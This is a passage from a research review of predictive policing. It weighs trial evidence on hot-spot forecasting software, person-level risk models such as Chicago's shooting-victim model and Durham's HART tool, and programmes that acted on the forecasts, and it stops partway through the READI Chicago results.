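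RAND offers three possible explanations for the overall result: the trial was too small, the police did not carry out the plan, or the forecasts added too little to what officers already knew. Some direct evidence supports the third. The predicted squares hardly changed from month to month, and officers looking at a new map during a ride-along said they already knew where the hot spots were. They valued the map less than the time the programme gave them to question people and gather information. RAND thought the maps might be more useful to officers new to an area.

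### Marked cars, unmarked cars and awareness in Philadelphia

Ratcliffe and colleagues studied how police should use forecasts, and largely did not test the forecasting software itself, a product called HunchLab. They randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups of five. In the first group, officers heard at roll-call about the squares where crime was forecast. The second and third groups also had a car dedicated to those squares, marked in one group and unmarked in the other, where the officers often wore plain clothes. The fourth group carried on as usual. The researchers ran a three-month phase on property crime in the summer of 2015, then reassigned the districts for a phase on violence that winter.

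| Change compared with usual policing | Property crime | 95% interval | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked car | −31% | −73% to +78% | +24% |
| Unmarked car | +13% | −57% to +184% | +4% |
| Roll-call only | +11% | −57% to +175% | +56% |

None of these changes is statistically significant. The 31% fall is smaller than the 60% that Taylor and Ratcliffe reported for the same marked cars because it includes the adjoining squares. The main analysis added those squares because officers could not drive around a single city block for eight hours. Ratcliffe told the National Academies workshop that the 31% fall amounted to three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares.

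Ratcliffe and colleagues acknowledge the low power and ask readers not to judge the results by statistical significance alone because, they argue, they were studying what happened in these districts rather than sampling a larger population. They call the evidence for marked cars "modest", which seems about right, especially as other research makes a deterrent effect plausible. When researchers described two passing police cars to more than 130 offenders, 63% said they would offend at another time or place and 23% said they would give up for the day. But the interval for Philadelphia runs from a 73% fall to a 78% rise, so it is unclear whether the cars had any effect there.

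The software may also work better than the trial showed. Its operators had to pick three squares in every district, even quiet ones. They also had to vary the squares slightly, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. In the control districts, 40% of daytime shifts had no property crime anywhere in the district. Even so, the software's squares and their surroundings covered about 7% of the area and contained 14% of the property crime.

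The trial could not separate the software's effect from that of the extra patrol because no group patrolled using an ordinary hot-spot map. The roll-call group came closest to testing the forecast without extra patrol, and there is no sign that the information alone reduced crime.

Crime displaced by the patrols does not seem to have cancelled out their benefits. The Los Angeles researchers counted crime across whole divisions, so their totals would have included crime that moved a few streets away. In Philadelphia, property crime in the eight hours after a marked car left was about 40% less likely than in control districts, but this result was also not statistically significant.

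### Why the hit rate in Plainfield was so low

PredPol, renamed Geolitica in 2021, also sold its software to Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Officials there say they never used it to direct patrols, which makes the city a useful natural test of the software's accuracy. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with the city's crime reports. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift. For burglary predictions, the rate was 0.1%.

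The rate is low mostly because the software made so many predictions. It produced about 80 a day, while the city recorded only 336 crimes of the predicted types in nearly ten months. Even if each of those crimes had fallen in a different marked square, the success rate would have been only about 1.4%. The algorithm that outperformed the analysts in Southwest Los Angeles scored about 1% on the same measure, with 46 crimes in 4,680 marked squares.

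Recall, the share of crimes that the software predicted, is more informative here and was also poor. According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), the software predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%. The journalists describe it as slightly better than throwing darts at a map, but they show no calculation of how many crimes random guesses would have predicted. In Southwest, the algorithm predicted nearly five times as many crimes as randomly chosen squares would have.

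At Plainfield's rate, officers would have to cover more than 230 marked squares, each for a shift of nearly 12 hours, to be present for one predicted crime. The company told the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software "may not be particularly effective in communities that have little crime". In 2023 Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, said it had not bought the prediction code.

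### What the software adds to a hot-spot map

The wider literature does not resolve what these trials left uncertain. Lee, Bradford and Posch (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Big Data-Driven Predictive Policing*, found only six field tests up to September 2022, and only three of those checked for displacement. One of the six, on traffic crashes in Nashville, had no control group, although the National Academies described them all as randomized. Several have little to do with forecasting software. In Lowell, Massachusetts, for instance, researchers chose hot spots from emergency calls and officers' impressions, and found that solving each place's particular problems reduced calls by about 20%.

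Lee and colleagues count five of the six as showing some benefit, but they wrongly treat Philadelphia's 31% as statistically significant. They also left out tools that use crime data alone, which excluded the Los Angeles trial. In slides for the National Academies workshop, they still answer "Not there yet" when asking whether the proven benefits outweigh the concerns (Lee and colleagues).

The review's 155 retrospective studies look far more favourable. Of the 134 that tested a prediction model, 130 reported good results, but Lee and colleagues suspect that researchers seldom publish failures. The exceptions include studies in which adding weather, hotel reviews or satellite images to crime data made no significant difference. Ratcliffe cited a Swedish study in which combining many kinds of data improved predictions, but data on past crimes alone still did "a really good job".

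A department that now sends patrols to the sites of last week's crimes would probably choose better places with an aftershock model, and would save its analysts some time. It might gain almost as much from a free map of the past year's crimes. A department that already patrols its chronic hot spots has no good evidence that buying software would reduce crime further. Testing this would take a trial of the kind RAND recommends, in which officers patrol in the same way with a forecast map and a hot-spot map. The trial would have to be very large, because switching between two good maps must affect crime less than adding patrols does, and even the effect of adding patrols was hard to detect in existing trials.

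### From places to people

The patrol trials provide little evidence about whether police or anyone else should act on forecasts about individuals. A marked car deters whoever happens to see it, and officers need not know who that is. Acting on a forecast about a person means responding to that person, for example with a warning, a search or an offer of help, and none of the trials compared such responses for people whom a model had selected. Shreveport's inconclusive result therefore does not show whether a list of likely shooting victims would work, and a clear success in Los Angeles would not have shown this either.

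People's behaviour may also be harder to predict than where crime will occur. Ratcliffe argues that place-based forecasts are accurate because opportunities for crime persist in the same spots. A badly lit car park is still there next month, whereas a man's risk of being shot can change within a day if a friend is killed or a feud ends. People can also react to being flagged, for instance by avoiding the police or accepting help.

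Mistaken forecasts about places and people also have different effects. When the predicted crime doesn't occur in a forecast square, police lose some patrol time, and residents may face stops they would otherwise have avoided. The criminologist David Weisburd, who reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that predicting crime where it doesn't occur is "a destructive issue" for this reason. A mistaken forecast about a person affects that person alone, and may continue to affect them in later encounters with police.

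The patrol trials are most useful as a guide to testing person-based programmes. A model that selects people should have to outperform a simple alternative, such as a count of past arrests or a list drawn up by outreach workers, just as PredPol should have been required to outperform a map of the year's crimes. Evaluators should also record what happens after the forecast, because Shreveport's two commands had the same kind of forecast but patrolled so differently that an average across them doesn't describe either one.

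## How accurately can a person's violence or victimization be forecast?

The best-tested forecast of this kind comes from Chicago, where a model selected 500 people, 83 of whom were shot in the next 18 months. That is 19 times the rate among everyone with recent police contact. But most of the 500 were not shot, and the list included only 2% of the city's shooting victims. Forecasts of who will commit violence improve much less on the base rate, and they are harder to check because police never identify who committed much of it.

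### How the Chicago model works

Heller and colleagues started with 12.7 million Chicago police records of arrests and reported victimizations between 1999 and 2019. Arrest records include an identification number based on fingerprints, but most victim records do not, and 73% of the general victim records also lack a date of birth. Software therefore had to estimate which records belonged to the same person. The researchers kept people with at least one arrest or two reported victimizations in the 50 months before a forecast, leaving 643,975 people across four forecast dates.

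The model uses 1,411 features to describe each person, including age, sex, race, police beat, and counts of arrests and victimizations by type of crime over periods from 30 days to the whole record. It also uses similar counts for people who were arrested with that person, or who were involved in an incident with them in which one was the victim and the other was arrested.

The model is a series of decision trees. Each tree sorts people into groups using a few questions, such as whether someone is under 23 or has had a gun arrest in the past year, and assigns each group a risk. The first trees give crude estimates, and the software then fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones, adding a small correction to everyone's score.

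Heller and colleagues built the model on two 18-month periods, tuned it on a third and tested it on a fourth, which began in April 2018. Testing on a random sample of people, as many researchers would have done, would have been too easy. People who offend together often get hurt or arrested around the same time, so one man's outcome in the training data could reveal his friend's outcome in the test. Some people appeared in both the earlier and later periods, but removing them from the earlier data made little difference.

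| | Top 500 | Top 4,244 | Everyone scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 4,244 | 327,181 |
| Shot within 18 months | 83 | 486 | 2,827 |
| Share of the group shot | 16.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| Share of scored victims in the group | 2.9% | 17.2% | 100% |
| Share of all the city's victims in the group | 2.0% | 11.5% | 66.6% |

The longer list has 4,244 names because that is how many people were shot in Chicago during the test. The figure of 83 has a 95% interval of 67 to 100, so the precision for the top 500 could plausibly be between 13% and 20%.

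A precision of 16.6% can justify spending a lot on prevention. Heller and colleagues value each gunshot injury at $2.3 million, based on a 1998 survey of what Americans would pay to reduce gun violence. At that value, the 83 shootings cost about $191 million. A programme that halved the risk for all 500 people would save half of this, or $190,900 per person. This calculation takes only the 16.6% from the forecast, which does not show whether any programme can halve the risk.

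### Why the model predicts injuries instead of arrests

In the early 2010s, fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest, and fewer than half of homicides did. A model trained on shooting arrests would therefore have data on a small and possibly unrepresentative share of the people who shoot others.

In an invented example, 20 people in 1,000 in each of two groups will shoot someone, but police arrest 10% of the shooters in the first group and 20% in the second. A model trained on arrests would put the risk of shooting someone at 2 in 1,000 for the first group and 4 in 1,000 for the second. The model would look perfectly calibrated because it would be tested against arrests too, and no one could tell from the arrest data that the groups are equally dangerous.

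Gunshot injuries mostly avoid this problem. Illinois requires hospitals to report them to the police, and in surveys, almost all jail inmates who had been shot said they had sought medical care. Heller and colleagues also compared the police count with that of the Gun Violence Archive, an independent group. For 2018 the police recorded 2,876 victims and the archive 2,906, and for 2019 the totals differed by two. The archive gets some of its information from the police, which makes the agreement slightly weaker evidence, but the case for using recorded gunshot injuries as the label is still strong.

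People at high risk of being shot are also more likely to be arrested for violence. Of the 500 people at the top of the list, 32 (6.4%) were arrested for a shooting during the test, compared with 0.2% of everyone scored. Most of the 500 were not arrested for any serious violence, but it is impossible to know how many of them shot someone because so few shootings lead to arrest.

### Accuracy for different groups

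Black Chicagoans appear in the scored population four times as often as white Chicagoans, although each group makes up about a third of the city. Heller and colleagues added up the risk scores in each group to check whether the model exaggerates Black residents' risk, as critics of police data would expect from this disparity. If 100 people each have a score of 2%, for example, the model predicts two victims among them.

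| Group | Actual victims among those scored | Predicted victims | People in the top 4,244 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men under 23 | 833 | 717 | 2,453 |
| Black men 23 and over | 1,378 | 1,308 | 1,415 |
| Black women | 227 | 184 | 1 |
| Hispanic men | 312 | 354 | 370 |
| Hispanic women | 35 | 32 | 0 |
| White men | 32 | 41 | 5 |

The model predicted about 8% too few victims among Black men and about 13% too many among Hispanic men. For Black men at the top of the list, the average predicted risk was 11.3%, close to the actual rate of 11.7%.

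A well-calibrated model can still make mistakes more often for some groups than for others. By the paper's counts, about 2.9% of the scored Black men who were not shot were in the top 4,244, compared with about 0.7% of the Hispanic men who were not shot. This is a real example of the conflict between calibration and equal error rates that Wang and colleagues describe for groups with different base rates.

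A model can also be calibrated for a group as a whole but wrong about people within it. If police patrol one Black neighbourhood more heavily than another, its residents may be arrested more often for the same behaviour. The model could then overestimate their risk and underestimate the risk of residents in the other neighbourhood, even if its average prediction for Black residents is correct.

### Most victims were not on the list

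Even the longer list missed 3,758 of the 4,244 people who were shot. The model had scored 2,341 of them but ranked them too low to be listed. The other 1,417 had too little recent contact with the police to get a score. About three-quarters of Black male victims had a score, compared with roughly half or fewer of victims in other groups.

The victims whom the model ranked too low to make the list averaged 0.2 arrests in the previous year, against 2.1 for the victims on it. Some of these shootings may be impossible to predict from any record, since a bullet can hit a bystander or miss its target.

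Only one of the 4,244 people at the top of the list was a woman, although at least 553 of the city's victims were women. Heller and colleagues suggest that domestic shootings may be harder to predict from police data, though their records do not show which shootings were domestic. A city that relied on this list alone would offer almost nothing to women at risk. To identify them, it would also need other sources, such as hospitals or domestic-abuse services.

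### How much the complex model adds

The patrol trials did not settle whether forecasting software beats a simple crime map. Heller and colleagues tested a similar question about forecasts for individuals by comparing their model with linear regression, a much older method that adds up a fixed weight for each feature. They also tried using fewer features.

| Model | Victims in its top 500 | Victims in its top 4,244 |
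|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, all 1,411 features | 83 | 486 |
| Linear regression, all 1,411 features | 74 | 443 |
| Decision trees, 10 features | 83 | 464 |
| Linear regression, 10 features | 63 | 419 |
| Linear regression, 10 features and their combinations | 71 | 439 |
| Decision trees, the person's own arrests only | 88 | 446 |
| Decision trees, age, sex, race and location only | 65 | 338 |

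With all the features, decision trees found about 10% more victims than regression, or 43 more people on the longer list. The differences in the top 500 are small enough to be due to chance. The extra 43 are worth finding if a programme can help them, but a city without the staff to run the complex model could get most of the benefit from a formula with ten features, which it could also publish and explain.

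Information about a person's associates added very little. Without it, the model still found 483 victims among the 4,244 people it ranked highest, perhaps because people with risky associates usually have arrest records that indicate their own risk. Removing race also made no meaningful difference, with the number of victims found rising slightly to 501. The forecast can still reflect race without using it directly, because police beat and arrest history can carry much of the same information.

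The last row of the table shows that a model using only age, sex, race and location, with no information about what anyone had done, found 70% as many victims as the full model. Much of the full model's accuracy could therefore come from identifying which kinds of people get shot in Chicago, and only part of it from distinguishing one young man from his neighbour.

Heller and colleagues did not compare the model with a plain count of arrests or with a list drawn up by outreach workers. They say they have no systematic data on how violence-prevention services choose clients now, so their results can't show how much better the model would do than current practice.

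### A harm score in Philadelphia

Forecasts of offending are harder to assess. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi's Philadelphia study, *Harm-focused offender triage and prioritization*, does not test a forecast, though it seems to show a formula beating police judgement. It scored people arrested for gun crimes in 2016 and 2017. Each past arrest earned points for its seriousness, taken from the state's sentencing guidelines. An arrest kept its full value for three years, and its value then fell to 6% by the tenth year. An arrest for robbery with a gun was worth 10.3 points at first and about 9.4 in its fifth year.

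Researchers compared the 60 highest scorers in ten districts with 60 people chosen by the districts' crime analysts and 60 chosen by detectives on a gun-violence task force.

| List | Average harm score | Average gun-crime arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 48.4 | 5.4 |
| District analysts | 24.1 | 3.1 |
| Task-force detectives | 21.4 | 3.7 |

Ratcliffe and Kikuchi did not follow the three groups to see who offended next, so their study gives no base rate, precision or recall for future offending. They conclude that the formula identifies harmful offenders better than experience or intuition, but their comparison of average scores is circular, because a list of the people with the highest scores is bound to have a higher average than any other list. The comparison of gun arrests is nearly as circular, because those arrests contribute to the score.

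The detectives may also have known things that arrests do not show, such as who was giving the orders. Only five of their 60 names were on the harm-score list. Ratcliffe and Kikuchi acknowledge that a gang leader who avoids arrest would score low, and suggest starting with the formula and adjusting the list using intelligence. A clear advantage of the formula is that the public can read it and argue about the points.

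Ratcliffe and Kikuchi also cite an earlier Philadelphia model, which Berk and others used in 2009 to predict which people on probation or parole would face a murder charge. The model produced about 12 false alarms for every correct prediction, a precision of roughly 8%.

### Durham's custody tool

The fullest published figures on forecasts of offending come from Durham, in the north-east of England. In 2016 the police there began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) on people they had arrested, to help custody officers decide, for example, whether to prosecute someone or divert them from court. According to the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence*, HART's developers built it from 104,000 custody histories. Like the Chicago model, it uses decision trees, but each tree votes separately on whether a suspect is at high, moderate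 or low risk. High risk means the suspect is forecast to commit a serious offence within two years, moderate risk means only a less serious one, and low risk means none.

ITPro's *Durham police look to AI for custody judgements* reported that HART's low-risk predictions were right 98% of the time and its high-risk predictions 88%. The test behind these figures appears in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016), a Cambridge master's thesis by Sheena Urwin, who was Durham's head of criminal justice. Urwin compared HART's forecasts for 14,882 custody events in 2013 with what happened over the next two years.

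| HART's forecast | Serious offence | Less serious offence only | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6.3% | 10.0% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Moderate risk | 4.9% | 32.5% | 13.6% | 51.0% |
| Low risk | 0.7% | 5.8% | 24.0% | 30.6% |
| Total | 11.9% | 48.4% | 39.8% | 100% |

Overall, 11.9% of suspects went on to a recorded serious offence. Among those HART rated high-risk, 33.8% did (its precision), and they made up 52.8% of all suspects who did (its recall). The 88% figure in the press matches the share of high-risk suspects who committed any offence, including minor ones. The 98% figure matches the share of low-risk suspects who avoided a serious offence, but 88% of all suspects avoided one.

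HART's developers expected many false alarms because Durham considered it worse to miss a serious offender than to overrate a harmless one, and they built that preference into the model. As a result, 25.8% of its forecasts were too high and 11.4% were too low. The campaign group Fair Trials criticises this as deliberate overestimation in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*. Berk recommends openly stated trade-offs of this kind.

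HART did worse in this test than its developers' figures had suggested. On the 2008–2012 data used to build it, high-risk forecasts had a precision of 48.5% and a recall of 72.6%. Urwin points out that crime patterns were changing, with recorded sexual offences rising steeply. Whatever the cause, a force that bought a similar tool based on its development figures would have found within a year that it performed worse than expected.

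Durham also compared HART with its own custody officers, who made forecasts for people arrested in 2016 and 2017. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports preliminary results in which HART put 53.8% of people in the right risk group and the officers put 52.2%. HART's lead was larger on low-risk forecasts, where it was right 78.8% of the time and the officers 66.5%. Thompson also reports that, of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, HART had rated 89.8% as high-risk. That is hard to reconcile with the 52.8% in Urwin's larger test, and the 89.8% may describe something else, as the 88% did.

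Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the work needed to keep it up to date and within legal and ethical rules. That work would have been hard to justify for a gain of 1.6 percentage points over its officers.

### Domestic-abuse forms against criminal records

Most police forces in England and Wales assess domestic-abuse cases with a form called DASH. An officer asks the victim 27 questions about topics such as threats, jealousy and strangulation, then grades the risk of serious harm as standard, medium or high. Victims graded high-risk are offered more help, so missing a high-risk case can leave a victim without the help they need.

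Forces apply the grades very differently. A 2014 inspection found that ten of 28 forces rated fewer than 10% of cases high-risk, while three rated more than 80% high-risk. *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases* (Grogger, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared the grades in Greater Manchester with later outcomes. In 11.8% of cases, the same couple came to police attention again within a year for violence with injury or a sexual offence. Officers had graded 8.5% of cases high-risk. Among these, the repeat rate was 15.6%, and they included only 11.2% of all the repeat violence. Picking the same number of cases at random would have caught about 8.5% of it.

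Machine learning did better with the same DASH answers, if missing a violent case is counted as worse than a false alarm. It did better still with two years of the couple's criminal records, and adding the DASH answers to those records improved the forecast very little. Grogger and colleagues therefore suggest using criminal records to prioritise incoming calls, and developing a better questionnaire to then screen out the false alarms.

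A more complex method alone would not have been enough. Turner, Medina and Brown (2019), in *Dashing Hopes?*, tried eight methods on the DASH answers from 41,570 incidents between partners or former partners at another large, unnamed British force. They measured how often each method ranked a victim who later suffered serious harm above one who did not. Random ranking would score 50%. The officers' grades scored 54.4% and a simple regression 59.6%, and none of the more complex methods did meaningfully better than the regression.

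The form seems to be the main weakness. No single answer was strongly related to later harm. Officers gave most weight to the victim's fear and to whether the abuse was getting worse, but neither predicted much. The abuser's history with the police was among the better predictors. This agrees with the Manchester result. However, the answers could be poor even if the questions are good, because a frightened victim may not tell an officer everything with the abuser nearby.

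If help for high-risk victims prevents violence, correct forecasts will look wrong. Turner and colleagues doubt that this explains much of the error, because officers graded only 3.7% of cases high-risk, and more than 90% of the victims who later suffered serious harm were not in that group.

### OASys and the National Data Analytics Solution

The accuracy figures for some widely used or well-funded British systems are much less informative. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System (OASys) to score people's risk of reoffending, and Statewatch found that they used it on more than 1,300 people a day. Evaluations of OASys mostly report ranking scores like the ones Turner and colleagues used, which show whether higher-risk people tend to rank above lower-risk people, but not how many of those rated high-risk go on to offend. Staff also use OASys mainly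 on people already convicted, so its accuracy would not apply to people the police have only stopped or arrested.

The National Data Analytics Solution, a Home Office-funded project led by West Midlands Police, tried to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife for the first time. In 2020 Wired reported that a coding fault in the training data had made the model look far more accurate than it was. The project abandoned that version before any police force used it in operations. First offences are especially hard to predict because the best predictor in the other studies, a record of similar incidents, is weaker or missing.

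### Comparing the results

The published figures look very different once each precision is set against its base rate.

| Forecast | Outcome | Base rate | Precision | Recall | Precision ÷ base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago model, top 500 | Shot within 18 months | 0.9% | 16.6% | 2.9% | 19 |
| Chicago model, top 4,244 | Shot within 18 months | 0.9% | 11.5% | 17.2% | 13 |
| HART, high risk | Serious offence within 2 years | 11.9% | 33.8% | 52.8% | 2.9 |
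| Manchester officers, high risk | Reported violence or sexual offence within a year | 11.8% | 15.6% | 11.2% | 1.3 |
| Unnamed force, officers | Reported serious harm within a year | 5.6% | 8.1% | 8.6% | 1.4 |
| Unnamed force, regression | Reported serious harm within a year | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.8% | 1.8 |

The last column somewhat favours the Chicago model, because its top 500 are the most extreme 0.15% of the people it scored, whereas HART rated 18.5% of suspects high-risk. Flagging a larger share of people almost always lowers precision. HART also could not have scored above 8.4 in that column, because precision cannot exceed 100%. Turner and colleagues give two figures for the officers' recall, 5.7% and 8.6%, and the table uses the one that matches their comparison with the regression.

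Even allowing for this, the best evidence is for predicting who will be shot, in one city and among people already known to its police. Among the 500 people ranked at highest risk, five were not shot for every one who was. By the rough test in the help-only argument, the benefit to a future victim must therefore be more than five times the burden on someone flagged by mistake. An offer of help could easily meet that standard. The list would be much less useful to police looking for shooters, since only 6.4% of the 500 were arrested for a shooting, though the share who shot someone may be higher.

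HART sorted arrested suspects into groups with clearly different rates of serious reoffending, as measured by later police records. This does not show that police can tell which particular suspect will be violent, or that a model can find future offenders among people with no record. Conditional supporters can fairly say that models did at least as well as officers in Durham and in the domestic-abuse studies, but the overall gain in Durham was small, and officers predicted poorly in the domestic-abuse studies.

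Wang and colleagues warn that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. This applies even to the Chicago model, which forecasts what happens to people under existing services and policing. A man at 8% risk who would accept help and leave a feud could gain far more from being on the list than a man at 20% whom no programme can reach.

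## Does acting on a forecast about a person reduce violence?

Two programs in Chicago acted on forecasts about individuals, and neither clearly reduced violence. In 2013, police told officers to contact people on a list of those most at risk of gun violence. RAND found no detectable difference over the next year in how often people on the list and similar people not on it were shot. In 2017, non-profit organisations began offering jobs and therapy to men at very high risk. A randomized trial found no significant change in its main measure of violence, although shootings fell sharply among the men referred by outreach workers.

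### Chicago's Strategic Subjects List

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model behind the police's Strategic Subjects List on evidence that homicide clusters among people who know one another. A person had a first-degree link if police had arrested them together with someone who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if police had arrested them with someone who had a first-degree link. The model added up each person's links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the estimated risk more steeply with each additional link. In early tests, it estimated that a few people with many links faced thousands of times the general public's risk. Saunders and colleagues thought such figures reflected the shape of the fitted curve more than real danger, and the developers capped the score at "500+".

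The police meant to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone with a score of 500 or more, but headquarters staff reviewed the names and changed part of the list using police intelligence. The 426 people on the final list averaged nearly 19 previous arrests, so most were already well known to officers.

Headquarters let the commanders of the city's 22 districts decide what to do with the names. In seven districts officers went looking for listed people, usually at home. In ten they made contact only if they noticed a listed person, especially one acting suspiciously, and in five they did some of both. One commander and a non-profit group that coordinates services visited people together to tell them or their families about the risk.

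Saunders and colleagues also watched 48 presentations at the meetings where commanders answer for crime in their districts. In 33 of them (68.8%) nobody mentioned the list, and in six more it came up but nobody discussed it. In the other nine, senior officers gave guidance, including on how to detain listed people for longer. The evaluators doubted that the police had a prevention strategy to evaluate.

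### What happened to the people on the list

The police would not choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues compared those listed with similar people who had been left off. There were some similar people to compare because districts with few high scorers had listed people with lower scores, while headquarters had passed over some high scorers elsewhere. The comparison group came from 17,754 people with at least one link to a homicide victim. The evaluators gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests, links and other characteristics, which gave the group an effective sample size of 273.

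| Outcome in the following year | Listed people relative to comparison group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.9 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.9 |

The confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are very wide. The list could have cut shootings of the people on it by more than half, or raised them by three-quarters, and this study would probably not have detected the change. The study provides little beyond evidence against a dramatic effect.

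The rise in shooting arrests is the only statistically significant result, and it is based on nine people arrested from the list and five from the matched group. Chicago police attributed the rise to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting. If so, the list helped to solve shootings without preventing any. Listed people were also about 50% more likely to have a contact card, the form an officer fills in after an encounter, but this extra contact did not account for the arrests.

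Two other explanations are possible. Police attention might have provoked some people into violence. Saunders and colleagues found no sign of this in their interviews, but too few arrest records gave the date of the shooting to settle the question. Headquarters may also have picked people it already suspected of shootings, and matching on arrest records can't rule that out.

Homicides across the city did fall after the list came out, by about 3.9 a month from a long-run average of 38. To check whether the list was responsible, the evaluators repeated the calculation as if it had begun in each of the previous six months. These placebo dates gave falls of between 4.1 and 6.3 a month, so the decline had started before the list came out.

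The list also included too few of the people later killed to explain the fall in homicides. The fall was 3.9 a month, or about 47 a year, but only three of the 405 people killed in the year after the list's release were on it. Keeping everyone on the list from being killed would have saved about three lives, unless it also reduced violence among the people around them.

### From 426 names to 399,412

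The developers kept improving the model, and reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. But nobody found out whether the better forecasts made the police more effective at reducing violence. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its study of the first version, the police announced that they were already using the fifth.

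By then the list had become a score for everyone Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years. It covered 399,412 people by July 2018, roughly one for every seven residents. It included people with a single arrest for a minor, non-violent offence but left out gunshot victims with no arrests.

The police also did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Each score forecast the next 18 months, so for most of 2018 officers were looking at forecasts for a period that had already ended.

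Many people who used the scores did not know what the scores meant. The only training material for commanders described version three, and two commanders told the inspector general's staff that they knew of no formal training. One commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department had identified 16.3% as gang members in its data.

Written orders allowed the police to use the scores to select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, although a bureau chief and several commanders believed the scores served only to choose people for visits that connected them with social services. People who received a visit could also face harsher charges if police arrested them again. Every officer could look up the scores, and the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors received some of them, so the program lacked the separation between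 services and police that help-only advocates depend on.

Chicago ended the programme in November 2019, after $3.8 million in federal grants. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, said that a study had shown the system was ineffective and that police should never have used it. If the group meant RAND's evaluation, it overstated the result, because that study covered only the first version and its sample was too small to show much.

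### Operation LASER in Los Angeles

In 2011, Los Angeles police began Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in one division, Newton. It combined patrols of hot spots with a list of "chronic offenders" in each division. Its designers compared it to laser surgery that removes tumours with little damage to the surrounding tissue.

Analysts scored people with a formula that anyone could work out by hand:

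points = 5 if a gang member + 5 if on parole or probation + 5 if ever arrested with a handgun + 5 if the record includes a violent crime + 1 for each "quality" police contact in the past two years

From 2017, each recent violent-crime arrest and each recent incident involving a gun added five points to a person's score. A hypothetical man on probation (5 points) who is listed as a gang member (5) and has one recent robbery arrest (5) and six "quality" contacts with police (6) would score 21, with the contacts adding more than the robbery arrest. The department said a "quality" contact was one where the underlying incident had involved a gun, but none of the documents it gave auditors defined the term.

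The 12 highest scorers in each division went on its list. The division's commander then assigned officers to follow up on them, for example by sending a letter, visiting them, looking for outstanding warrants or checking that they were complying with parole.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that each division ran its own version of the programme. Of the eight divisions auditors visited, five took names from officers' informal suggestions, and two never used the points. Four sent letters. Two did nothing further about the people they had listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact them every day.

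Many of the people selected did not fit the programme's purpose. Of the 637 people in its database, 112 had no points. Only 255 had detailed scores, and 44% of those had at most one recorded arrest for a violent crime. About half had no recorded arrest for a gun crime.

The programme seems to have changed little for many of the people on the list. About 30% had no recorded activity after they were listed. When officers tried to check on or contact someone, they failed to find the person about 70% of the time. The auditors could not tell whether roughly half of all the entries, including most of the arrests and stops, were related to the programme, so they could not assess its effect.

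An earlier evaluation was much more favourable. Justice & Security Strategies, a research firm, credited the programme with a 56% fall in Newton's homicides, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. This is a larger fall than chance alone would usually produce, and violent crime did not fall significantly in the 18 divisions used for comparison. But the firm had helped to design the programme and received about $413,000 of the $900,000 spent on it. Newton also got the patrols and the list at the same time, so its results can't show whether listing people made any difference. The auditors knew of no later study there or in the 15 other divisions that adopted the programme.

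In April 2019, a month after the audit, Police Magazine (2019) reported that police chief Michel Moore planned to scrap the system for identifying individuals.

### READI Chicago

READI Chicago (the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative) offered far more than a visit. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues tested it with 2,456 men in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods (*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, 2023). A model used police records to identify some of the men as being at highest risk. Outreach workers referred others, and a smaller number came from prisons and the local jail. The researchers then randomly selected half of the men to receive an offer.

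The offer was 18 months of paid work, for up to 29.5 hours a week, starting at $11 an hour. Men began with jobs such as cleaning parks or packing meals, and could move on to better-paid ones. Three mornings a week they also attended group cognitive behavioural therapy, which paid $25 a session. There they practised noticing the snap judgements that can turn an argument into a shooting, and responding differently. Outreach workers recruited the men, settled disputes at work and helped with problems such as homelessness and court cases.

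The men referred through all three routes were in great danger. Over the next 20 months, the control group suffered 11 shootings or homicides per 100 men, 52 times the rate for the average Chicagoan. Many men were also willing to take part, and 55% of those offered a place attended at least one day. Attendance was about the same in a school programme for teenage boys at much lower risk.

The trial's main outcome was an index of three equally weighted measures of serious violence. The index fell by about 0.05 standard deviations among participants, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The three measures did not all move in the same direction.

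| Change over 20 months | All participants | Adjusted p | Outreach referrals who took part | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests for shootings and homicides | −65% | 0.13 | −79% | 0.03 |
| Shootings and homicides suffered | −12% | 0.8 | −43% | 0.08 |
| Arrests for other serious violence | +11% | 0.7 | Small fall | Not significant |

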